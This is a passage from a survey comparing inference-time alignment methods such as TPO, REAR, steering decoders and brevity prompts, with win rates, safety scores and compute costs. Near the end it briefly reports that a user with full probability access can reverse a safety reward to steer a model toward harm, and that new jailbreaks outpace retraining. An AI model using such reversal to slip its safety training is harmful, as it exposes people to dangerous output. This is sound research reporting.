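| TPO, five rounds of 20 answers | 55.7% | 37.8% | 89.6% |
| Meta's retrained version | 34.9% | 36.9% | 88.7% |

After two rounds, TPO's raw win rate is 17 percentage points higher than DPO's. Controlling for length cuts that lead to less than one point, so most of it probably came from longer answers. The same control cuts the longer search's lead over Meta's version from 21 points to one. TPO therefore roughly matched retraining but didn't clearly beat it. The XSTest figures combine correct answers to safe prompts with correct refusals of unsafe ones, so we can't tell from them whether over-refusal changed. The reward model that had guided TPO also scored two other tests, of harmlessness and general preferences.

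Revision can improve a model that has already had preference training. For a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, TPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 45.7% to 53.4%. TPO failed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose reward fell over successive rounds. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model following written feedback less well.

Li and colleagues calculate that TPO takes about 9.3 quadrillion operations per question, while DPO's one-time training took about 72,840 quadrillion. By these figures, TPO will have used more operations than DPO training after roughly 8,000 questions, which a popular service would receive quickly.

 

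Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, compared steering with prompting more directly, because the user's preference was already in the prompt. On one test of following stated preferences, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.0 with ordinary decoding. Two older methods that adjust token probabilities scored 68.5 and 64.2. REAR samples 16 answers and picks the one with the highest

λ × log P(answer given question and preference) − (λ − 1) × log P(answer given question),

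with λ set to 20. This favours answers that the instruction makes much more likely, and it raised the score to 74.1. A tree search with the same formula reached 77.7. When the base model instead judged its own 16 answers, the score was only 69.0, so the extra sampling doesn't explain most of the gain. An instruction to be brief could serve as a scorer in the same way, without any training, but the study didn't test this.

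Steering also helped when the instruction was far back in the conversation. With five unrelated turns between the preference and the question, the score fell to 13.3 with ordinary decoding and 33.4 with the tree search. After 100 turns, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2.

Other results are less favourable to decoding. On a coding task in *EnchTable* (2025), a decoder that restricts token choices lowered the share of unsafe answers from 63% to 50%, while a fixed safety instruction lowered it to 28%. The instruction also reduced usefulness more, scoring 0.43 compared with the decoder's 0.53. In *To Intervene or Not* (2026), small aligned models guided larger ones at uncertain tokens, and some combinations did worse than the unguided model.

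### Asking for short answers

Prompting is a strong baseline for making answers shorter. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on factual questions. The instruction "Answer briefly" shortened answers by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened them by about 60%. Adding a word limit to the prompt, predicted for each question by a small trained model, shortened them by 53%. Fine-tuning one model on short human answers made its answers about 25% longer relative to the human ones, though this was a single basic attempt.

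The shorter answers also matched the reference answers better, but that is weak evidence of quality. The measure was word overlap with short references, which penalises extra words whether or not they are useful. In about 19% of the answers the researchers examined, the essential part didn't come at the beginning. A decoder that only makes stopping more likely could cut those answers off before the essential part.

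Instructions work less well on reasoning. *SEER* (2025) found that asking for concise reasoning usually shortened it only a little, though results varied widely between models. A conciseness scorer may help more there, but the only direct comparison here between a length instruction and decoding is DeAL's summarization test, which didn't involve reasoning or a recent model.

### Which method fits which situation?

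Token-by-token steering requires access to the base model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that no model provider allowed complete access. They also showed that a user with full access can reverse a safety reward and steer towards harm, which might make providers hesitate to allow it. Developers who can only request answers can still use Best-of-N or TPO. Some decoders have further requirements. For example, the small guide model in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) must share the large model's vocabulary.

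Steering is most attractive when rules change often or differ between customers. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) points out that retraining may not keep up with new jailbreaks. A prompt is even quicker to change, so a developer would normally try that first and add a scorer if users can get around it. Retraining makes more sense for a stable policy and heavy traffic, because decoding methods often add computation to every answer (*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, 2026). Retraining is also better when the base model almost never writes the kind of answer required, since most decoders can only choose among the model's likely continuations.

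A product can use a safety classifier without steering the model. A filter that blocks an answer, for example, leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The system in *Safety Context Injection* combines filtering with prompting: it blocks clearly dangerous requests and adds safety information to the prompt for the rest. Google's LaMDA came closer to steering, but it used its scorers only to choose among complete replies.
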